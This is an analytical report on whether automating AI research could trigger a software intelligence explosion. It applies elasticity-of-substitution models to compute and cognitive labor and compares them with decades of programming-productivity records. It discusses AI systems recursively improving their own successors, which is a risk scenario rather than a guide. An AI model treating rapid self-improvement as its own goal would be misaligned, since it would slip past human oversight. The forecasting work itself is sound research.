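# What historical software engineering productivity tells us about automating AI research

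## Why records of programming bear on AI research

AI research needs thinking to come up with ideas and computers to test them. AI companies now hand a growing share of the thinking to AI systems. If they handed over all of it while the number of chips stayed the same, progress might speed up greatly, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. Progress might instead stall, because all those AI researchers would be waiting for time on the same computers. Nobody has a record of such an event, but there are several decades of records from computer programming, where people and computers also produce something together and where the supply of computing grew enormously.

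The possible change is large because software can be copied. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose many signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, estimates that there are thousands of frontier AI researchers today and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. Opinions differ widely on what these automated researchers would achieve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to make so much progress in a single year that AI will at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects fast but not runaway progress, and estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

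### The two inputs

Cognitive labor is the thinking that people or AI systems do in research, such as forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, writing the code and interpreting the result. Research compute is the computing power that experiments use. Suppose a researcher suspects that a change to the training method would let a model learn from less data. To find out, the researcher trains one model with the change and one without, and compares them. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers cannot learn which of their ideas work without compute, and that compute is useless without researchers to come up with experiments worth running.

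An AI company uses its computing power to run experiments, to train the models it releases, and to run those models for users. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Running finished models cost a further $1.8 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI used.

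Automated research would add another use for chips, since the automated researchers would need them to run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) calculates the number of these researchers by multiplying the compute available for running models by the efficiency of the algorithms, then dividing by the compute one researcher needs. If better algorithms double the efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Cognitive labor can therefore grow without new hardware, while the number of chips for experiments stays the same.

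This is the mechanism behind a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI software while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses "software" to mean nearly everything other than the hardware: the structure of the model, the training algorithm, the methods for obtaining good data, and the "scaffolding" of tools and prompts around a finished model. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formal definition that excludes temporary bursts. It requires that, with chips and human researchers held fixed, the growth rate of AI technology keep rising by at least some constant proportion as the technology improves.

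Fixed hardware is a simplifying assumption, and Forethought expects that companies would keep adding chips. The assumption isolates the feedback loop that could run fastest. An explosion that needed new chips and factories would be slower and easier to govern, a point Forethought also covers in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Assuming fixed hardware also makes the disagreement explicit. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that current trends point towards an AI system able to design and develop its own successor, "given enough compute". The two sides dispute whether a fixed amount of compute would be enough.

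### Complements and substitutes

The case for a stall starts from the observation that machine learning is an empirical field. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents it as an exchange between a sceptic and an advocate, in response to an argument from Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. The sceptic says that researchers must run experiments to know what works, and that experiments take compute. The advocate replies that researchers could make the best possible use of the available compute and then keep up a very fast pace. The sceptic answers that with fixed compute the pace must eventually fall, because the easy discoveries come first and later ones need more experiments.

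The argument for a speed-up is that careful thought can replace some experiments. Whitfill and Wu mention better experimental design, better selection of which ideas to test, and small trials in place of large ones. Forethought adds that researchers could stop unpromising experiments early and make every part of the process more efficient. How far careful thought could replace experiments is a question about substitution, and economists have standard terms for it.

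In a restaurant kitchen, for example, cooks and stoves are complements, because with a single stove a second cook helps a little and a tenth adds almost nothing. A dishwashing machine and a person at the sink are substitutes, because either can clean the plates, and more of one makes up for less of the other. Most pairs of inputs lie somewhere between these cases.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing, and a firm shifts towards computing to keep its costs down. If it ends up with about 5% more computing per worker, σ is about 0.5. If it ends up with about 20% more, σ is about 2. Two inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

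To get from this measure to a forecast of output, both sides commonly use the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is cognitive labor. For programming, Y is the software produced, K is the computing available to programmers and L is their work. All three are scaled to equal 1 at the start. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters at that point, and labor has weight 1 − α. The outer exponent, 1/ρ, ensures that doubling both inputs doubles output.

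The substitution parameter ρ (rho) equals (σ − 1)/σ. It is negative for complements and positive for substitutes, and it equals 1 when the inputs are perfectly interchangeable. When σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1 − α). The table below shows how output changes when labor grows but compute does not, with equal weights (α = 0.5).

| σ | ρ | Relation of the inputs | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor |
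|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | Complements | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | Cobb–Douglas | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Substitutes | 4.3 | 30 |

Output in the three cases differs by a factor of about two when labor increases tenfold, and by a factor of 15 when it increases a hundredfold. At that point, output in the top row has almost reached a ceiling. A modest disagreement about σ therefore leads to very different predictions for a world with millions of AI researchers.

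σ alone does not determine how much a little extra labor would help today. That also depends on the output elasticity of labor, which is the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in labor with compute held fixed. The output elasticity of compute is defined similarly, and in a Cobb–Douglas function both elasticities are constant and equal to the exponents. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so 1% more labor yields 0.55% more progress, and ten times the compute makes progress 2.8 times as fast. A member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, guessed that ten times the compute would make the Gemini program perhaps five times as fast. That implies an output elasticity of compute of about 0.7, well above Greenblatt's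 0.45.

When the inputs are complements, their output elasticities change as the balance between them changes. In the top row of the table, labor's output elasticity starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 once labor has grown tenfold. At that point, adding labor raises output very little unless compute also grows, because compute is the scarce input, with an output elasticity of 0.91.

### Programming as a test case

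Economists have estimated σ for many industries, mostly for workers and physical capital in manufacturing. Forethought objects that such estimates often come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change the ratio of labor to compute by several orders of magnitude. This is much less of a problem for programming. The Bennett School at the University of Cambridge (2023) conservatively estimates that computation costs about a hundredth of what it did in 2000, and it had been getting cheaper for decades before that. Programmers' capacity for thought did not grow nearly as much. The inputs to programming are also similar to those in AI research, much of which consists of writing and testing code.

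Output also has a long record. Since the 1970s, researchers and companies have counted lines of code and, later, the functions that a finished program performs for its user. Economists divide spending on software by a price index to estimate the real amount produced. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, divides that amount by the number of software developers in the United States to track output per developer over time. All of these measures have faults, but together they let us compare the inputs to programming with its output.

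Programmers use computers to edit a program, translate it into a form the computer can run, and test it, but the finished program may run on different machines. In the 1970s, for example, a faster computer in a customer's payroll office shortened the monthly payroll run but did not directly shorten the months spent writing the payroll system. A faster computer in the programmers' own office let them find out sooner whether a change worked. The programmers' computers are the closer counterpart to research compute because they govern how quickly someone can test an idea. General figures on the falling cost of computation include both sets of machines, so they need to be used with care in this comparison.

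The separation is imperfect. Plentiful computing on the customer's side also saved labor indirectly, because programmers no longer had to make their programs fit small, slow machines and could use more convenient languages that waste some computing power. It also made new kinds of software worth writing, which raised the demand for programmers without making them more productive.

A software intelligence explosion would also reverse the pattern seen in programming, where computing became abundant while labor stayed scarce. Labor would become abundant, and compute would be the scarce input. The CES function uses the same ρ for both situations, so an estimate from programming applies to AI research only if ρ really is the same in both. The programming record cannot confirm that it is.

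### Two opposed readings

Suppose that programmers' output grew slowly while their computing grew enormously. People who accept this description can still draw opposite conclusions from it.

On the bottleneck reading, programming productivity rose slowly because one scarce input limited it. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the wider economy, where machines improve rapidly but the humans working beside them improve slowly, and these "weak links" restrain growth. In programming, the weak link was human thought, and no amount of computing could make up for it. If AI supplied unlimited thought, the weak link would become the supply of experiments. Automated AI research would then disappoint, just as faster computers disappointed those who expected them to multiply programmers' output.

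On the labor-shortage reading, the same record is encouraging for automation, because AI would supply the labor that was scarce. Decades of slow progress despite abundant computing would then mean that a lot of work was waiting for someone to do it, and a sudden supply of capable AI programmers would get it done.

Both readings are compatible with the same value of ρ. For the complements in the table (ρ = −1), ten times the labor yields only 1.8 times the output if the two inputs start in balance. If compute is already a thousand times more plentiful relative to labor than that, ten times the labor yields 9.9 times the output, because the added workers have idle compute to use. The readings therefore differ partly on whether AI researchers today have compute to spare, as most programmers came to have, or already have to wait for it.

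## What intelligence-explosion models assume about compute and labor

Anyone who uses the CES function to forecast automated AI research has to choose a value of ρ. If ρ is negative, a fixed stock of compute limits the pace of progress, however many AI researchers a company runs. Much of the debate over a software intelligence explosion concerns how high this limit is. Forecasters also need a model of how progress changes over time, because the limit describes only a single moment, and during an explosion better algorithms supply more labor while new ideas become harder to find.

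### The ceiling

To find the ceiling, hold compute at its starting value, K = 1. The CES function becomes:

Y = [α + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is −1, then L^ρ is 1/L, which shrinks towards zero as labor grows. The same happens for any negative ρ, though more slowly when ρ is close to zero. With unlimited labor only α remains inside the brackets, so output approaches a maximum that it can never pass:

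maximum Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights on compute and labor (α = 0.5) and ρ = −1, a company with infinitely many AI researchers would make progress at only twice its starting pace. The maximum speedup is about 6x for ρ = −0.4 and 32x for ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0, the function is Cobb–Douglas and has no maximum.

| ρ | σ | Output with 1,000 times the labor | Output with 100,000 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
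|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ when σ is just below 1, rising more than fivefold between σ = 0.71 and σ = 0.83.

The weight α matters too. It is the output elasticity of compute at the start, and estimates of that differ. With ρ = −0.2, Greenblatt's figure of 0.45 gives a ceiling of 54, while the Google DeepMind employee's guess, which implied about 0.7, gives 6. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who uses α = 0.5 throughout his calculations, considers α less important than ρ.

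### Epoch AI's objection

Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in early 2025, used complementarity to argue that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely. Earlier work at Epoch AI had put the chances at about even if researchers' effort were the only input. Erdil and Barnett think this assumption is probably wrong, because research also needs data from experiments. They point out that, of the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, both at about three to four times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that the comparison cannot show how far thinking could replace experiments.

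They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used a 2014 study's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labor and capital in US manufacturing. They concluded that complementarity this strong would stop an explosion before software became ten times as efficient.

The calculation behind that conclusion is unclear, so Davidson had to reconstruct it. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, so progress could be at most about six times as fast as today. It would then slow down as ideas became harder to find. His reconstruction limits the speed of progress, whereas Erdil and Barnett described a limit on total improvement. A company progressing at six times today's speed could still improve its software a thousandfold if it kept going long enough. Whether progress fizzles therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find as well as on σ.

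Epoch AI also drew on the history of programming, noting that researchers had already automated much of their programming work, first with specialized libraries and later with AI coding tools, but that the benefits to research had been "rather marginal". Erdil and Barnett take this as a sign that the tasks within research are complements, so speeding up one leaves the others limiting overall progress. They add that it is not direct evidence of how well thinking can replace experiments. They concede that all of this evidence is weak and that σ could be 1 or higher in AI research, but they treat an explosion as unlikely by default.

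### Davidson's replies

Davidson regards compute bottlenecks as the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to their strength. One reason is that most estimates cover a short period, such as the year after a firm hires more workers. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, and the Cobb–Douglas function describes long-run economic growth well. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms cannot make good use of an influx of workers at first, but later invent production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might invent such methods for AI research within days or weeks.

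The long-run pattern comes from economic data, but the timescale of days or weeks is a judgment, and it is doubtful if finding better ways to do research itself takes experiments. Davidson also borrows a thought experiment from Greenblatt, in which a vast number of AI systems replace an experiment completely by working through a neural network's arithmetic by reasoning alone. The example is meant only to show that no strict ceiling exists in principle. It is of little help when hardware is fixed, because the AI systems would use far more computing power than the experiment they replaced.

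Industrial data cover only a narrow range of labor-to-capital ratios, which is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing figure. Davidson adds that economists use the CES function partly because its mathematics is convenient, and that nobody has tested it over the range an intelligence explosion would cover. But these objections weaken every forecast that uses the function. They do not show that the true ρ is higher, since bottlenecks outside the observed range could also be worse.

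Estimates from industry also measure only the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times, slightly more than an unlimited number of workers would achieve if ρ = −0.4. The sample is small and the company is hypothetical, but if the guess is roughly right, either ρ is higher than in manufacturing or making researchers better avoids bottlenecks that adding researchers does not.

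Another reply is that there may be several routes to better AI. Besides making experiments smaller or better designed, researchers could improve the scaffolding around finished models or use AI to produce better training data. Davidson expects a company to choose whichever route depends least on compute, so a bottleneck would stop progress only if it blocked every route. This is a judgment too, because nobody has measured how much any of these routes would improve AI. A company that had used up the gains from the route needing the least compute would have to turn to routes that need more.

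Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The range comes from asking what maximum speed would be believable if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined a company today. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible, which rules out values of ρ below −0.3, and a maximum below 30 times somewhat implausible, which rules out values below −0.2. These views rest on conversations with AI researchers and on a list of things that abundant labor could do. The range for ρ therefore restates an opinion about the maximum speed and is not separate evidence that the maximum is high. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low maximum.

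Within this range, Davidson expects compute bottlenecks to make little difference early in an explosion. The table above partly supports this. With 1,000 times the labor, output is 10 times its starting level for ρ = −0.2 and 32 times for ρ = 0. Both increases would be dramatic, but the threefold gap between them is substantial, and it grows to 16-fold with 100,000 times the labor.

Davidson gives a "very tentative" 10–40% chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. The definition is demanding because it requires effective training compute to grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the whole increase would have to come from better algorithms.

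### How research effort improves algorithms

To model the process over time, Whitfill and Wu use a law that goes back to a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones:

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and Ȧ is its rate of increase. F is research effort, calculated from research compute and cognitive labor using the CES function that earlier gave Y. The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research.

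The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort wasted when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort raises the pace of improvement by only about 50%.

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. Dividing both sides of the law by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(φ − 1) × F^λ. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as algorithms get better, unless research effort increases. With φ = 0.5, for example, making the algorithms four times as good halves the growth rate for the same effort. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth there has required ever more research.

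Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu assume that each AI researcher can fully replace a human one. Once AI researchers greatly outnumber humans, doubling algorithmic efficiency (A) roughly doubles total labor. Growth becomes explosive if this extra labor more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find.

### The conditions for explosive growth

The outcome depends on how strongly Ȧ responds to A once all these effects are combined. Suppose Ȧ is proportional to A^n. If n is below 1, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve. If n is 1, growth is exponential. If n is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate, and in the model A reaches infinity in a finite time. Whitfill and Wu calculate n for each range of σ, holding research compute fixed.

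When σ is below 1, research effort F has a ceiling. As labor becomes abundant, F approaches that ceiling and stays nearly constant, so A affects its own growth only through the factor A^φ. Explosive growth then requires φ > 1. But if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

When σ equals 1, research effort is K^α × L^(1 − α). Compute is fixed and labor is proportional to A, so effort is proportional to A^(1 − α). Raising this to the power λ and multiplying by A^φ gives A^n, where n = φ + (1 − α)λ. Extra labor always helps, but it helps less when compute's weight in research, α, is larger.

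When σ is above 1, labor can replace compute. Once labor is abundant, research effort grows in proportion to it, and n = φ + λ. The weight α no longer appears because the fixed stock of compute has become unimportant.

The outcome depends heavily on σ. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use central values equivalent to α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.75. With these values, n is 0.75 when σ is below 1, 1.05 when σ is exactly 1, and 1.35 when σ is above 1. They assume that σ is exactly 1, so their central case produces an accelerating explosion by a narrow margin. They express the same condition as r > 1, where r is the returns to research effort, and these values give an r of 1.2.

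### Why the ceiling does not settle the matter

Removing the ceiling does not guarantee acceleration. If φ were 0.65 in the example above, n would be 0.95 at σ = 1. Software progress would then gradually slow, even though unlimited labor could in principle make it arbitrarily fast.

Progress can accelerate for a while even when there is a ceiling. The condition for σ below 1 describes the eventual outcome, when labor is extremely abundant. Before that, the pace depends on labor's output elasticity at the time. Once AI systems do nearly all the research, progress accelerates as long as φ plus λ times this elasticity is greater than 1. With Davidson and Houlden's values, the elasticity must exceed 0.42. It starts at 0.5, so progress accelerates at first even when the inputs are complements.

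How long the acceleration lasts depends on both ρ and φ. With ρ = −0.2, it ends once labor has grown about fivefold, when labor's output elasticity has fallen to 0.42. By then research effort has only doubled, although its ceiling is 32 times the starting level. With ρ = −0.4, the acceleration ends after labor has little more than doubled. But if φ were 0.9 instead of 0.75, acceleration with ρ = −0.2 would continue until labor had grown about 3,000-fold. Even with a high ceiling, the explosion will be short if ideas become harder to find too quickly.

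A sudden influx of labor can also speed up progress greatly without making it keep accelerating. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies cognitive labor by 900. They expect this to make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They consider separately whether progress then keeps accelerating, using a Cobb–Douglas function, in which labor's output elasticity remains 0.5 after the influx. In a CES function with ρ = −0.2, the same influx would raise research effort about tenfold but cut labor's output elasticity to 0.2. In that case, with their values for φ and λ, the growth rate would jump and then decline.

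World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* calls this effect in the wider economy "endogenous dampening" and notes that a Cobb–Douglas function assumes it away. Davidson and Houlden lower their estimate of r to allow for scarce experimental compute, but their model has no ceiling on research effort. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion fits more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it fits in more than ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase.

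Better algorithms may also raise the ceiling that a fixed stock of chips puts on research progress. If they let the same chips run proportionally more useful experiments, both inputs to research grow together. The exponent n is then φ + λ whatever the value of σ, so complementarity between the inputs does not hold back progress. Davidson uses this argument against Epoch AI. Sceptics reply that progress depends on near-frontier experiments, and that better algorithms do not let the same chips run more of those.

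### Measuring the feedback loop directly

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value of σ by adding up all the effects of better algorithms on the pace of further improvement, including the direct effect φ and the effect through more capable AI researchers. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises that pace by more than 1% in total. A company could in principle measure this response without knowing the formula that produces it.

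The measurement would apply only to the present, because the response can weaken later. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". In their example, training a model requires two processes that initially use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, the total falls by only half. Shortages of human labor, data, or compute (for experiments, for training, or for running AI researchers) could also weaken the loop. In a 2026 note for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors write that they do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

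Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calibration using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the score, and that each further doubling takes twice as much research effort. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% for the feedback loop to sustain itself. From AI engineers' reported productivity gains, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% on average since coding agents appeared. That average is too low to sustain the loop, but they also find that the loop has been getting stronger.

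Even a loop that passes the threshold takes time to complete each cycle. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that if building each new generation takes some fixed minimum time, AI capability cannot reach infinity in finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. This rules out the most extreme outcome of the equations, but progress could still be faster than exponential.

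### More tasks or cheaper tasks

The models so far treat AI labor as a single quantity, in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's October 2026 model, research consists of many different tasks, some of which AI can perform while humans have to do the rest. AI progress increases the share of tasks that AI can perform, which Tadepalli calls capability, and reduces the compute needed for tasks that AI already performs, which Tadepalli calls efficiency.

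Research tasks are complements, so an explosion requires AI both to automate more tasks and to become more efficient. With Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity between tasks, σ = 0.61, unlimited AI labor on half of all research tasks could raise output at most about sixfold, because human researchers would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. The company would need enough AI labor to approach these limits. If AI became able to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company would have to spread the same compute over more work. Efficiency gains act like population growth in these models, because they increase the number of AI researchers that the chips can support.

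Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return on research. Whenever cumulative research input doubles, efficiency must more than double, and so must the limit set by the tasks that only humans can do. Tadepalli estimated the efficiency return by combining four measures of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls. Half the weight went to the compute needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Efficiency grew by an estimated factor of about 2.5 a year, while staff at leading AI companies, the measure of research input, grew by a factor of about 2.4. The return was therefore 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

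There is no public list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimated the automated share using METR's time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to better software. Tadepalli then used human completion times for 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate how research work is spread across short and long tasks. On this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that remained for humans. The capability return was 3.45, far above the threshold, but this result depends on METR's tasks resembling real AI research.

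Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Insufficient efficiency alone prevented an explosion in 37%, and insufficient capability alone in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect noisy historical data. For instance, the four estimates of efficiency growth run from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

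Uncertainty about σ hardly affected these results. This does not necessarily contradict Whitfill and Wu, because the two papers define σ differently. In Whitfill and Wu's model, σ measures how well thinking can replace compute for experiments, and the amount of that compute never grows. In Tadepalli's model, σ measures how well one research task can replace another, and AI keeps reducing the share of tasks that need a human. In the central case, that share shrinks so quickly that the capability condition would hold even if tasks could not replace one another at all.

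Compute appears in Tadepalli's model only as the hardware on which AI researchers run. The model leaves out the compute they would need for experiments and for training new models, so it cannot show whether a shortage of compute for either would stop an explosion. Tadepalli also considers a calculation that counts experimental compute among the inputs to past research. Under that calculation, research input grew about 3.2 times a year instead of 2.4. Assuming the same efficiency growth, this lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.8, which is too low for an explosion.

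## Output per programmer since the 1970s, set against the growth of computing

Using programming as a test case requires knowing how output per programmer and the amount of available computing have changed over time. Engineers have timed computers on standard tests for decades, but no such test exists for programmers' output. Researchers, consultants and government statisticians have instead counted instructions, functions or dollars, each for a different group of programmers over a different period. Most of their estimates of annual growth in output per programmer before 2022 are between zero and about 4%.

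### Counting lines of code

The best-known early figures come from OS/360, the operating system IBM wrote for its mainframes in the 1960s. Frederick Brooks, who managed the project, reports in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that the groups writing its control programs produced 600 to 800 debugged instructions per person per year. The groups writing language translators, which turn programmers' code into machine instructions, produced 2,000 to 3,000. That is roughly 3 to 12 instructions per working day, including time spent on planning, testing and some support.

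Brooks's book also gives figures from Joel Aron of IBM, whose programmers on large systems averaged 10,000 instructions a year when their parts of the system hardly interacted, 5,000 with some interaction, and 1,500 with a lot. Brooks's rule of thumb was that compilers are three times as hard to write as ordinary business programs, and operating systems three times as hard as compilers. The ninefold difference between business programs and operating systems is larger than any change over time in the later records. Average output can therefore rise or fall just because programmers switch to different work.

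These early figures don't show a trend on their own, but they can be compared with an estimate for 2006. *Software Productivity Trends and Issues* (Tate, 2017), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, starts from an estimate that 68,000 developers with security clearances could produce 75 million lines of code that year. That is about 1,100 lines each, well within the range that Brooks reported for the 1960s.

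Counting lines of code understates the progress programmers made in forty years. The OS/360 figures are for assembly language, in which each statement usually corresponds to one basic operation of the machine, while a single line in a later language can do the work of several such statements. Brooks's notes cite a 1971 article by W. M. Taliaffero, who found that programmers wrote about 2,400 statements a year whether they used assembly language, Fortran or Cobol. If that holds generally, lines per programmer will stay flat while better languages make each line more useful.

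### Counting functions

A function point is a unit of software size based on what a program does for its user, such as the data it accepts, the reports it produces and the files it maintains. So a payroll program should have the same number of function points in Cobol as in Java, however many lines each version takes.

Tate cites two estimates by software consultants. David Longstreet estimated that function points per hour grew about 4% a year across the industry from 1970 to 2000, or about 3.2-fold in total. Nobody counted function points before the late 1970s, so the early part of this estimate must be a reconstruction. Capers Jones estimated that defense programmers produced 4.2 function points per month in 2000 and 6.75 in 2013, a rise of 3.7% a year. The two rates are similar, but Jones's figures cover only defense software, so they do not extend Longstreet's industry-wide estimate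 beyond 2000.

Tate projected whether the US military would run short of programmers, assuming that demand for new code grew by 15% a year, the workforce by 5% and output per developer by 4%. On those assumptions, defense would have 135,000 developers in 2020 and need 290,000. The assumptions are rough, but the forecast shows the kind of backlog expected under the labor-shortage reading.

Donald Reifer, another consultant, found slower growth when he compared 1,000 projects from 93 organizations with an earlier set from 2000 (*Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century*, 2017). Over the decade to 2010, output per month of work rose by 31.8% in commercial projects and 17.1% in defense projects. Reifer summarizes this as 2 to 3% a year, although the defense figure works out to 1.6%.

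Reifer and Jones therefore disagree about defense programmers by a factor of two, for nearly the same years. Part of the difference may come from their units. Reifer measures size in lines of code and converts function points into lines. Tate notes that the number of function points per line has been growing, so output in lines should grow more slowly than output in function points.

QSM's *Long Term Trends in Software Development* covers the largest set of projects and shows the least encouraging trend. Its data come from more than 10,000 business projects finished since 1980, for tasks such as payroll, billing and order entry. QSM sells estimation tools and services, and its clients supply the data. Between the 1980s and the 2010s, the average amount of new and changed code per project fell by about 67% while average effort fell by about half, so the amount of code produced per hour of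 work fell by about a third. Function points per project fell by 59%. If effort fell equally in the projects that reported function points, output per hour by that measure fell by just under a fifth.

QSM prefers its own productivity index, which combines a project's size with the effort and time it took. The index peaked in the 1990s, fell, and has been essentially flat since 2000. QSM suspects the peak was partly artificial, because many projects in the late 1990s involved repairing old programs that could not handle dates after 1999, work that needed little original design. Removing those projects would make the later decline look smaller but would not produce growth after 2000.

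### Dividing sales by a price index

Nobody counts all the lines or functions written in a country, so national output figures are based on spending adjusted by a price index, called a deflator. If sales per developer rise by 2% while software prices fall by 2%, real output per developer rises by about 4%.

Bessen (2026) used this method in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* to produce the Boston University series mentioned at the start of the report. Real US software output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. By 2025, output per developer was about two and a half times its 2003 level. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, because the number of developers also rose.

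Bessen calls the recent data only suggestive. If growth had continued at its earlier rate, output per developer in 2025 would have been just 6% lower than measured. An error of two percentage points a year in the price index could account for the whole acceleration.

Fleming (2023), in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology*, studied three US industries: software publishing, data processing and hosting, and computer systems design. Their real output per developer, programmer or tester grew by 3.1% a year from 2002 to 2020. The rate falls to 2.5% if analysts, support specialists and other computer occupations are also counted.

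The table below lists the growth rates. The unit of output and the group of programmers change from row to row, so the rates are not independent measurements of the same quantity.

| Source | Measure of output | Programmers covered | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longstreet, cited by Tate | Function points per hour | Whole industry | 1970–2000 | About 4% |
| Jones, cited by Tate | Function points per month of work | Defense | 2000–2013 | 3.7% |
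| Reifer | Lines of code per month of work | Commercial | 2000–2010 | 2.8% |
| Reifer | Lines of code per month of work | Defense | 2000–2010 | 1.6% |
| QSM | Productivity index | Business systems | Since 2000 | About 0% |
| Fleming | Real sales per developer | Three US industries | 2002–2020 | 3.1% |
| Bessen | Real software output per developer | United States | 2003–2022 | 3.9% |
| Bessen | Real software output per developer | United States | 2022–2025 | 6.0% |

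### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement concerns how to count existing code, since open-source libraries now supply a large part of many finished programs. Suppose a team writes 10,000 new lines and combines them with 100,000 lines that other people designed for reuse, so the customer receives a program of 110,000 lines. QSM counts only the 10,000 new lines. Reifer gives reused code 15% of the weight of new code, which brings the total to 25,000.

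If teams reuse more code than they did in the 1980s, QSM's figures understate the growth in what each team delivers. QSM acknowledges that reused code makes up a significant portion of delivered software, but it cannot correct for any change because fewer projects now report how much unmodified code they include. Open-source code is free, and spending data capture reuse only as far as customers pay for the resulting software.

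Lines of code have other faults as a measure of output. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*, Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues point out that the count depends on how programmers lay out their code, and that most of the work in software engineering does not directly involve code. A programmer who spends a week replacing 5,000 clumsy lines with 1,000 clear ones has improved the program but reduced its line count.

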